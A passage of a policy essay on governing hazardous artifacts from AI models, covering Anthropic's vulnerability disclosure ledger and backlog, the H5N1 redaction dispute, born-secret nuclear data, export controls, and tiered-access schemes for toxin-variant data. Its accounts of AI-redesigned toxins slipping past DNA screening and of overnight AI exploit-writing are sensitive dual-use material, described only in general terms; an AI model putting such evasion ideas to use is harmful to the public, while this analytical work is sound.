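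4. Anthropic aims to publish when the time runs out or a patch appears, whichever comes first. It generally holds back the full technical details for 30 days after a patch, so that users have time to install it.

These limits apply to reports sent from 1 January 2027. Maintainers who receive a report before then have 90 days.

### A report that anyone can check later

Until a report is public, outsiders can't tell whether it exists or whether Anthropic has changed it. The company therefore publishes a ledger of hashes, which are fingerprints like those Google published for its secret circuits. Anthropic uses the hash function SHA-3-512, which turns a file of any length into a 512-bit string. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string, or to find two files that share a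 string.

Suppose a chess fan wants to prove on Sunday that she predicted a tournament's winner on Friday, without revealing her prediction early. On Friday she writes "Maria will win" in a file and publishes the file's hash. On Sunday she publishes the file, and anyone can compute its hash and check that it matches the one from Friday. But if the tournament has only 20 players, a rival could hash all 20 possible sentences on Friday and see which one matches. The fan can prevent this by adding a long string of random letters to the file before she hashes it.

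A report on a software flaw is already too long and detailed to guess word for word. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains how the company commits itself to one:

1. Anthropic puts the finding into a file with a fixed layout, so that the same content always gives the same hash. The file includes the project's name, the flaw's location, a description, severity ratings and steps for reproducing the flaw.
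2. It computes the file's hash and enters it in the ledger with a date.
3. It sends the maintainers their report.
4. It publishes the file when the disclosure window closes.
5. Anyone can now hash the file. If the result matches the ledger, the file is the one that Anthropic committed to.

| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Before the maintainers know | The hash and the commitment date |
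| After the report goes out | Also the report's status, severity ratings and the date of discovery |
| After the window closes | Also the project, the type of flaw and the file itself |
| If Anthropic withdraws an unrevealed finding | Only the hash, the date and a note of the withdrawal |

The ledger gives attackers very little information. Each new entry is a weak level 1 disclosure because it omits the name of the flawed program. Unlike the rivals who read Google's announcement, someone who learns only that a flaw exists somewhere in open-source software doesn't know where to look.

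The ledger also has limits as evidence. The commitment date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared, so saved copies of the page are more reliable evidence of timing. A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the report, but not that the flaw is serious. A company could also hide a finding by leaving it out of the ledger.

The ledger still allowed an outsider to see that Anthropic was missing its own disclosure deadline, although it could not make the company meet it. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, written for the security firm VulnCheck, Garrity examined the ledger about three weeks after its launch. He counted ten unpublished findings that had already passed the 90-day limit and 168 more that would reach it within a month. In November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure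 policy timelines* (2026) acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity findings were still overdue and gave their maintainers another 30 days.

### When finding outruns fixing

The overdue findings are part of a much larger backlog. The table gives the figures on Anthropic's dashboard for 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
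| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |
| Made public | about 100 |

The last figure is approximate because the dashboard has no total for it. It lists 95 public entries in CVE, the standard catalogue of software flaws, and a few flaws that have only a GitHub advisory. The stages are also not a strict sequence, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without a firm's review. Some of those reports may be false alarms.

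Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them, as far as Anthropic knew. The number of unreported findings also grew, from 21,423 when Garrity wrote to 32,879 by November. The earlier figure is the 23,019 possible flaws the models had produced, minus the 1,596 Anthropic had reported. Many of the unreported findings will turn out to be mistakes or duplicates, but people have to review them to find out, and Anthropic says this review is what limits its pace.

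Maintainers have a similar problem. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, his slides for an October talk, Stenberg (2026) recalled a flood of reports about flaws that AI models had made up. The project stopped paying for reports in February 2026. Newer AI-assisted reports are much better, but each still takes hours or days to assess, and several people often submit the same one because they run the same tools. Fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick.

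Finders can do more of the assessment themselves. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. Anthropic also tries to agree on a manageable pace with maintainers before it sends many reports to one project. Pacing reports is considerate, but the disclosure deadline starts only when a report is sent, so a flaw waiting in the finder's queue has no deadline, and somebody else may find it in the meantime.

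Such rediscovery seems to be becoming common. When security analyst Himanshu Anand reported a flaw that let customers of an online shop pay nothing, the company told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. In another case, a researcher and several Linux distributors agreed to keep a flaw secret for five days while they prepared patches. Other people who had independently found the same type of flaw published it within hours, before any distributor was ready.

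An invented example shows how much this matters. If someone else has a 10% chance of finding a flaw in any given month, the chance that they find it within three months is

1 − 0.9^3 ≈ 27%

If AI models raise the monthly chance to 40%, it becomes

1 − 0.6^3 ≈ 78%

A one-month window would cut the second figure to 40%. Anthropic gave rising rediscovery as a reason for shortening its window.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, had announced a similar change three days earlier. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) explained that the team would now publish each flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a patch existed. The limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Project Zero used to wait up to 30 more days for users to install a patch, but dropped this because attackers can work out the flaw from the patch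 almost at once. Anthropic has kept a wait of the same length. Silvanovich's argument is convincing about well-equipped attackers, but the extra month may still slow those with weaker models.

Shorter deadlines make it more likely that a flaw will be published before its repair is ready, giving every attacker a flaw that perhaps only a few would have found. Software companies raised this concern with Project Zero, so it is lowering its deadline in steps. They also feared that their staff would rush to fix the flaws Project Zero reported ahead of more serious ones, or would stop trying to meet a deadline they considered impossible. A shorter deadline helps only if repairs speed up too, and Stenberg's experience suggests that this will require more people to assess reports.

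### The bird flu papers

Delaying a paper about a dangerous virus may achieve little, because a virus can't be patched as software can. In 2011 the US government instead tried to have the dangerous details removed from papers about one such virus.

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it have died. In 2011 two research teams made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which resemble people in some aspects of how they catch flu. Until then, scientists had not known whether H5N1 could become able to spread this way among mammals. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands sent his team's paper to the journal *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin sent his to *Nature*.

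The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert committee that advises the US government, reviewed both papers before publication. In December 2011 it unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government passed this on as a nonbinding request. The board's members explained their reasons in an article reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), and called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences.

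The public would have received roughly level 2 on the disclosure scale. But laboratories that watch for dangerous strains could use the full details, so officials promised a secure system for sharing them with people who had a legitimate need. No such system existed, and according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*, the editors of both journals wanted to know how it would work before they decided whether to cut the papers.

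In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought 22 participants together in Geneva, where they read the full and redacted versions under tight security. They agreed that redaction was not workable for these papers. Both teams had used well-known methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. The people who needed the details were spread over many countries, and nobody had settled who would approve these recipients, how to send the details securely or how to keep them confidential.

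Export law was a further obstacle. It generally exempts information that anyone may read, but not a paper whose methods go only to selected readers. US and Dutch export controls took effect once the researchers had agreed to redact their papers, according to CIDRAP's *Export controls still blocking publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study*. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, said in an NPR report carried by WRVO (2012) that officials had first led the board to believe the details could be shared with people who needed them, but later said that legal and security problems ruled out sharing them with only some people.

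At the end of March the board reversed its advice. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains that Fouchier and Kawaoka had clarified their results and revised their papers. Most members now thought that the mutations did not produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They had also seen new evidence that knowing the mutations might help laboratories watch for dangerous strains, and they worried that withholding health information would damage international cooperation. The board unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions from Fouchier's paper after further revision. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper could help someone do harm in the near term and that health agencies were not yet equipped to benefit from it.

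The US government accepted the board's advice in April, as The Scientist reported. Fouchier also needed an export permit from the Dutch government, which he applied for under protest and received. Both papers were in print by the end of June, so the attempt to redact them had instead delayed them by about six months.

The board called a sharing system essential but did not give the lack of one as a reason for its reversal. Without such a system, the choice was between publishing the details to everyone and withholding them even from health laboratories. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential* (2012) noted more generally that the policy that is best for security may harm public health, and vice versa.

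Redaction is probably harder now than in 2012, when the question was whether a knowledgeable scientist could fill in the missing details. Today a less knowledgeable one could ask an AI model to help. The owner of an AI-written design could test a redaction by giving the redacted text to another model and seeing how much it restores. If the model restores the missing details, the redaction is useless, but passing this test would not prove the redaction safe, since a later model might restore them.

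### Secret from the moment of creation

US law goes much further for nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, created a category called restricted data. It covers all data on designing, making or using nuclear weapons, producing special nuclear material such as plutonium, and using that material to produce energy, except data the government has removed from the category.

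Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but restricted data is secret as soon as it exists, whoever creates it. Lawyers therefore often call it "born secret". A physicist's bomb design would be restricted data even if she worked it out at home and had never seen a government document.

The definition depends on the subject and doesn't mention the author. Read literally, it would cover a weapon design as soon as an AI model wrote it, even if the model derived it from public physics. It is uncertain how a court would apply the definition to a model's output. The company running the model might also struggle to comply, because some of the official guides to what is secret are classified.

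The best-known test of the law came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by the freelance journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the design together from published material, interviews and visits to weapons factories, without access to classified documents. He did so partly to argue that secrecy was stifling public debate about the weapons. The government said that the article contained restricted data and asked a federal court to block publication.

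Judge Robert Warren stopped the article in March. He doubted that it was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes enormous resources, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one faster. The Soviet Union's experience with Fuchs's documents supports this distinction. Warren also reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would take away some of the magazine's freedom for a while, whereas the damage from wrongly allowing it might be impossible to undo.

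The order lasted about six months. The publicity encouraged other amateurs to look for the same secret. One of them, the computer programmer Charles Hansen, wrote a letter containing much of the same information as Morland's article, and a newspaper in Madison printed it in September. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. No higher court decided whether the government may treat a private citizen's own work as born secret.

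### What export rules leave alone

Restricted data covers only nuclear subjects. Export controls are the main restrictions on private information about many other sensitive technologies. The US Commerce Department controls items with both civilian and military uses, along with the information needed to develop, make or use them. The State Department has separate rules for weapons. Under both sets of rules, showing controlled information to a foreign colleague inside the United States can count as an export.

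The Commerce Department's rules do not apply to most published information, meaning information available to the public without limits on sharing it. A book in a library, a talk at an open conference and a page on a public website can all qualify. The rules also exempt the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. They still cover some published material, including some encryption software and computer files for making gun parts.

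Under these exemptions, a company may need a licence to email a controlled design to one trusted specialist abroad, but not to post it publicly. The rules make some sense, because the government can hardly control what everyone already has. But they discourage the cautious sharing that the bird flu board wanted.

Export controls apply to text and code written by an AI model as they do to a person's work, because they depend on what the information is about and who receives it. A model's design for a controlled item is controlled while the company keeps it private, and usually stops being controlled once the company publishes it. The exemption for fundamental research fits AI output less well, because it depends partly on whether researchers intend to publish, and a company may not have decided whether to publish a result that its model has just found.

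During the bird flu dispute, Burns (2012), a lawyer who blogs about export law, objected to applying export controls to information at all. Officials would have to decide what counts as fundamental research, and he saw no good standard for doing so. He preferred to rely on classification for truly sensitive information. However, outside the nuclear field, the US government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, which excludes most of what a private company's model might discover.

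### The free-speech objection

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought Morland's article was different because it contained technical information about a weapon and Congress had specifically authorised courts to stop the release of restricted data.

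Readable code also has some legal protection. In the 1990s the law professor Peter Junger wanted to put encryption programs on his website, but export rules required him to get a licence. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech covers source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court left open whether the export rules were justified despite this protection. Its reasoning suggests that an owner has a stronger legal claim to publish a readable program than a compiled one that hardly anyone can read. The readability that lets people learn a dangerous method from an artifact may therefore also make the artifact harder for the government to suppress.

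An AI model has no recognised right to free speech. This probably matters little if a person or company publishes what the model wrote, since publishers have their own rights and courts have recognised a right to receive information.

Apart from legal objections, the best argument against censorship is that it hides the evidence people need to judge it. If officials suppress a harmless design, few people can notice the mistake. Warren's point about irreversible damage is a good reply when the design could help someone start an epidemic, but a weak one when users can install a patch within days. It is also much weaker if someone else is about to publish the same thing.

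### Who decides, and who can check

The three controls differ in how long they last, who imposes them and how much outsiders can learn about the decision.

| Control | How long it holds | Who decides | Who can check the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated disclosure | Usually weeks or months, with a planned end | The finder, under its own policy | Anyone, after publication |
| Redaction | Until someone publishes or works out the missing part | Authors and editors, sometimes at officials' request | People who may read both versions |
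| Restricted data | Indefinitely in law, about six months for *The Progressive* | Congress and the Energy Department, with courts settling disputes | People with security clearances, and judges |

Coordinated disclosure is the easiest to check because the secrecy is meant to end. Even so, outsiders have no say beforehand. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, April 2026), Bruce Schneier and David Lie objected that Anthropic alone was choosing which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first, and that nobody outside could tell how often its model raised false alarms. The dashboard now gives a partial answer by showing that outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. But Anthropic gives priority to serious flaws, and the firms have not reviewed 31,590 of the models' findings, so the overall false-alarm rate could be much higher.

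Redaction makes the public rely on the few people who can compare the versions. In the bird flu case, even they disagreed. The board first voted unanimously to withhold the details, then split over Fouchier's revised paper. Readers who had seen neither version could not judge whether the paper or the board had changed more.

A legal ban is even harder to check. In the *Progressive* case, the magazine's lawyers needed security clearances to read the secret filings and could not discuss them freely with their clients. The editors refused clearances because they would have had to promise to keep the information secret, so they could not read parts of the government's case against their article.

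## Deciding who may read the artifact

An owner can let approved people use or read an artifact under set conditions instead of publishing or hiding it. *Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) develops this approach for AI models. The developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets people interact with it remotely. The developer has to limit what users can do and prevent them from getting around those limits by modifying or reverse-engineering the model.

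AI researchers had mostly debated which parts of their work to publish. That debate treated software as information. Shevlane pointed out that software is also a tool, which people can use without owning. A developer can change or close a service at any time, but cannot take back information it has shared.

Structured access suits models because most users only want the answers. People who check a readable artifact need to know how it works, so the owner has to give some of them the information that structured access normally withholds.

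### Four kinds of permission

The bakery with the dough program could give outsiders any of four permissions.

| Permission | Disclosure level | What the outsider can take away |
|---|---|---|
| Query the program on the bakery's computers | 3 | Answers |
| Run a compiled copy | 4 | The copy, and whatever an AI model can recover from it |
| Read the code in a secure room | 5, or 6 with the working notes | Whatever the reader remembers |
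| Take a readable copy | 5, or 6 with the working notes | Everything, permanently |

SecureDNA, a system the MIT Media Lab launched in 2019, offers the first kind of permission. Companies that make DNA to order check each order against a list of dangerous sequences, and a thief could use that list as a catalogue. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* explains that SecureDNA encrypts both the order and the list and compares them in encrypted form. This keeps the customer's design private and prevents anyone from extracting dangerous sequences from the list. But an inspector who can only send queries cannot easily find out what the list leaves out.

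Giving out compiled copies used to be a reasonable compromise, but they protect much less now that GPT-6 Astra can reverse-engineer most compiled programs of moderate size. An owner who wants to protect know-how should let people query the artifact instead of giving them a copy.

A secure room, like the one in Geneva where experts read the bird flu papers, stops readers from copying a text but not from learning it. The rule in the dough program fits in one sentence, so any baker could remember it, but nobody could memorise ten thousand exact temperature readings. In Bostrom's terms, secure rooms protect against data hazards much better than against idea hazards. A cryptographer who read the HAWK attack in a secure room could probably reconstruct it at home.

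### Rewritten toxins

The closest real case of structured access to a hazardous artifact began at Microsoft in late 2023. Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a scientist there, wondered whether AI design tools could rewrite a toxin so thoroughly that the screening software used by companies that make DNA to order would miss it. These companies are a useful checkpoint because a dangerous protein can do no harm until somebody makes it, but their software mostly looks for similarity to known natural sequences.

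Researchers designed thousands of variants of the toxin ricin on a computer, and the screening software at two large DNA companies did not catch them. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 72 proteins, made up of 62 toxins and ten viral proteins. The researchers predicted the shapes of roughly 70,000 variants to estimate which ones might still work. Results varied among the screening tools, and some flagged hardly any of the variants that seemed most likely to work. The researchers then developed patches that greatly improved detection. In July 2024 they told the members of an industry group of more than 40 companies and organisations about the weakness and the patches.

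The team made none of these proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) cite later laboratory work with harmless proteins, which suggests that the design tools tested may not be good enough to keep a protein working while getting it past the patched software. They conclude that patched screening is effective against widely used design tools, but expect it to fail if future tools can design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones.

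Wittmann recalled in a Microsoft Research podcast that the first patches took a week or two, and that the team then spent 18 months to two years deciding what to publish. Some experts told them to release everything because nobody can build defences without the details. Others said such information should never be released because the consequences of misuse could be so severe. The team also found it difficult to choose whom to consult. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, they reasoned that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to include in the consultation.

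### Tiers for the protein data

The team's December 2024 preprint left out many details. When the team submitted the paper to *Science*, the peer reviewers asked for some of them. In response, the team set up tiered access with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva. For each kind of material, the researchers considered how much it would help someone who could already assemble the public design tools. This comparison let them publish more than the preprint had, though they still held back three kinds of material.

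| Material | What it might save a malicious reader |
|---|---|
| The rewritten sequences | Setting up the design tools |
| The sequences, with a record of which ones the software flagged | Also finding out which ones get through |
| The code that produced them | Building and adjusting the whole system |

Sequences and code belong at level 5 on the disclosure scale. The screening record is closer to level 6 because it shows which attempts worked. People without access to these materials get the published paper, which is somewhat above level 2 because it explains the general approach.

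Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Tessa Alexanian, the organisation's technical lead, said in the podcast that the committee expects to approve most people and looks for reasons to refuse. Someone without a recognisable institution can explain why. Refused applicants receive the reasons and can reply. Horvitz writes in *When AI Meets Biology* that approved users sign agreements that include confidentiality terms. The system also provides for declassifying material once the risk subsides, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS cannot continue. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the work indefinitely.

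Horvitz believed that no leading scientific journal had formally endorsed such an arrangement before. It gave the reviewers much of what they wanted and gave other researchers a way to repeat the work, which the bird flu board had wanted in 2011 but could not arrange. It is harder to judge whether the arrangement works well in practice. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues put the data from their 2026 study under the same system, but do not report how many people have applied or how many IBBIS has refused.

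### Grading data and tools

Other proposals would restrict material earlier, before anyone has used it to design something dangerous. Developers train biological AI models on genetic data, and data on viruses that infect people may help a model design more dangerous ones. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares two plans. A policy article in *Science* proposes controlling the training data, while *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes controlling who uses the finished tools.

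In a framework published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation, Carter and Butchello want stricter access for riskier tools, but also want owners to weigh security against fair access. NTI says they drew on interviews with more than 20 experts. Controlled access would also make it harder for users to remove a tool's other safeguards.

Judd (2026), in a memo published by the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, proposed tiers for biological data held by the US government. The data are spread across many repositories, and AI models can now combine them in ways that nobody anticipated when the original arrangements were made. Judd argued that controls would make it safe to open more of the data. That is plausible for data that agencies currently withhold, but controls on already public data would reduce access and could do little about existing copies.

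Yassif, also of NTI, would focus on the very large datasets that scientists will generate in coming years. Nobody has settled how broad the controls need to be. A model may learn something dangerous from other data if they cover only viruses that infect people, but much broader controls will burden thousands of biologists whose work is harmless.

OpenAI already gives some users more access to its models than others. It gives select institutions more detailed answers on biology that has both good and harmful uses, while still blocking help with weapons, according to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a separate scheme that requires organisations to explain who they are and what they plan to do. These schemes control who may question a model, but not what happens to a design after an approved user receives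 it.

### Defenders first

Anthropic used structured access to give defenders a head start. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave a limited group of industry partners and open-source developers access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could secure important software before others had models of similar ability. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) expected such models to help defenders more in the long run, but warned that they could help attackers more at first if their developers released them carelessly.

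The partners had access to a model. Anthropic handled the artifacts that the model produced separately, through coordinated disclosure, and sent each report of a flaw only to the maintainers of the affected software. Carlini and colleagues could describe most of the possible flaws only in general terms, because fewer than 1% had been fully patched when they wrote. They acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify.

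The head start was probably too short for much open-source software. By early November, open-weight models had probably matched or nearly matched Mythos Preview, but maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. That figure excludes any flaws the partners fixed in their own products, and there may be many.

The schemes differ in what they control, and therefore in what the owner can take back.

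| Scheme | What it controls | What approved people receive | Can the owner withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBBIS protein data | Artifacts | Sequences, results or code | Not once someone has a copy |
| SecureDNA | An artifact | Answers to queries | Yes |
| NTI framework (proposed) | Models and other AI tools | Use of a tool | Yes, if it stays on the owner's computers |
| OpenAI's biology access | Models | Fuller answers | Yes, but not answers already given |
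| Project Glasswing | A model | Use of Mythos Preview | Yes, but not results already obtained |
| Anthropic's flaw reports | Artifacts | A report on the maintainer's own software | No |

### Deceived gatekeepers and disloyal readers

A confidentiality agreement lets a custodian take a reader to court after a leak, but it does not remove the artifact from the internet, and a person planning an attack is unlikely to worry about a lawsuit.

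The custodian may also approve the wrong person. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* describes a test in which 36 of 38 DNA suppliers filled orders from an invented organisation that had no laboratory. This is worrying for IBBIS, whose application process borrows from DNA companies' customer checks. A committee with few requests can investigate each one more thoroughly than a supplier with a constant stream of orders, but only if it has the staff.

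Approving an organisation also means trusting its employees. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and had a working exploit by morning. One disloyal employee of a Glasswing partner might therefore do great damage without being a security expert. If an employee instead leaks a copy of the artifact, the owner may never find out who did it unless each reader's copy carries a hidden mark.

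### How many readers to approve

Every additional reader might leak the artifact, but might also notice a mistake that everyone else missed. Suppose that each reader has a 1% chance of leaking it in any year and a 30% chance of spotting a particular serious error, and that readers act independently. With *n* readers who keep their copies for five years,

chance of a leak = 1 − 0.99^(5n)

chance that someone spots the error = 1 − 0.7^n

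| Readers | Chance that someone spots the error | Chance of a leak within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66% | 14% |
| 10 | 97% | 39% |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 92% |

On these invented figures, increasing the number of readers from three to ten is arguably worth the risk, while increasing it from ten to fifty adds a great deal of risk and almost no scrutiny. An owner can also reduce the risk by shortening the time readers have access. If ten readers have the artifact for one month, the chance of a leak during that month is about 0.8%. They will still remember the main idea afterwards, so a time limit works best for artifacts that are too long or too exact to memorise.

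Real readers do not find errors independently. Ten people with the same training may all overlook the same error, so it is better to choose people from different fields than to choose more of them. A security company found the bugs in Google's checking program because it could read the program. In a closed review, Google would have had to think of inviting security specialists to examine work on quantum circuits.

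Restricting access makes mistakes more likely to go uncorrected, even when every reader is honest. An owner can recover part of the benefit of publication by releasing everything that is not hazardous, such as the specification and the test results, and by using zero-knowledge proofs for claims that people can check without reading the artifact.

### Power over the readers

Whoever approves the readers gains power over everyone who needs the artifact. Shevlane discussed the objection that structured access to models would centralise power in this way. In Project Glasswing, for example, Anthropic chose the partners, and a software company outside the group had to start its repairs later than a competitor inside it.

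Rules that look neutral can also favour wealthy institutions. OpenAI's special access programme requires a service agreement with the company. A virologist at a small university in a poor country may not have one, even though the next outbreak may begin where they work.

Delays in approving access also exclude people. PhysioNet, which provides medical data to researchers, announced in *Delays in reviewing applications for credentialed access* (2026) that staffing changes in one research group would significantly slow its approvals. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, researchers can apply for large technology companies' internal data. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that they had filed almost 50 requests by May 2026, about seven months after the process began, and that no researcher had yet obtained access. Neither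 case involves anything like a toxin design, which might need slower and more careful checks.

Supporters of structured access can reasonably reply that withholding the artifact altogether would concentrate power even more, because only its owner could read it. In the protein study, restricted access gave researchers outside the team a way to get the data, when they would otherwise have had only the paper. But that argument does not justify leaving every decision to the owner.

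An expiry date would limit how long the owner can restrict access. IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, but someone has to decide that it has, and a cautious committee may never do so. With a fixed date, the material becomes public unless the owner can persuade someone to extend the restriction.

An outside appeal would help people whom the custodian refuses. IBBIS gives its reasons and invites a reply, but the reply goes back to IBBIS. A separate panel would be less inclined to defend the original decision.

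An independent custodian, rather than the company that made the artifact, decides who may read it. IBBIS is fairly independent of Microsoft, and an endowment gives a donor less influence than a yearly grant would. But Alexanian co-wrote the protein study, so her organisation is guarding material she helped produce. A shared hub, another of Shevlane's suggestions, might save smaller owners the cost of building their own controls, but one hub for everybody would concentrate power again.

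These measures help prevent arbitrary decisions, but they do little for a researcher who cannot afford to travel to a secure room. To reach such people, the owner or a public body would have to pay for rooms in several regions and for enough staff to answer requests quickly.

### One artifact and its readers

In a hypothetical case, a hotel chain asks an AI model to test its security, and the model writes a short program that opens any door fitted with a popular brand of electronic lock. The manufacturer can repair the locks, but technicians have to visit two million doors, which will take about a year.

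| Who | What they receive | Disclosure level | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent auditors | The program and the model's notes, in a secure room | 6 | Two weeks, after which they publish their conclusions |
| The lock manufacturer | A readable copy | 5 | Named engineers only |
| Hotels | A service that tells them which of their doors need repair | 3 | Each hotel can ask only about its own locks |
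| Lock researchers and rival manufacturers | The program, in a secure room | 5 | Approval by an independent custodian, with an outside appeal |
| The public, at first | A hash of the program | 1 | None |
| The public, once repairs begin | The brand, the number of doors affected and advice to use the inside latch | 2 | None |
| The public, after 18 months | The program | 5 | An outside panel can delay release by six months at a time, giving its reasons |

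The auditors see the most because they must confirm that the program works and that the notes contain no sign of a worse weakness. They come from different fields and have no financial ties to the hotel chain. The manufacturer needs to read the program to design a repair. A hotel needs only a list of doors, and the limit on its queries keeps a thief from using the service to look for vulnerable hotels.

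Rival manufacturers have a good claim to read the program, since their own locks may have the same weakness. They also have the most to gain from embarrassing a competitor, so they may read it but do not receive copies. The program is short enough for them to remember how it works, and the custodian has to accept that risk so that the rivals can make their own locks safer.

Access to a dangerous protein would need to be divided differently. DNA synthesis companies, rather than the lock manufacturer, would receive the sequence so they could screen orders for it. Because the people at risk would have no quick fix, the outside panel might have to postpone public release many times.

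The hotel plan also needs instructions for handling a leak. If the lock program appears online in the fourth month, the custodian should tell the public about the inside latch the same day, and hotels should repair ground-floor rooms first. The researchers and rival manufacturers should receive full copies at once, since secrecy would no longer protect anyone and they may be able to help.
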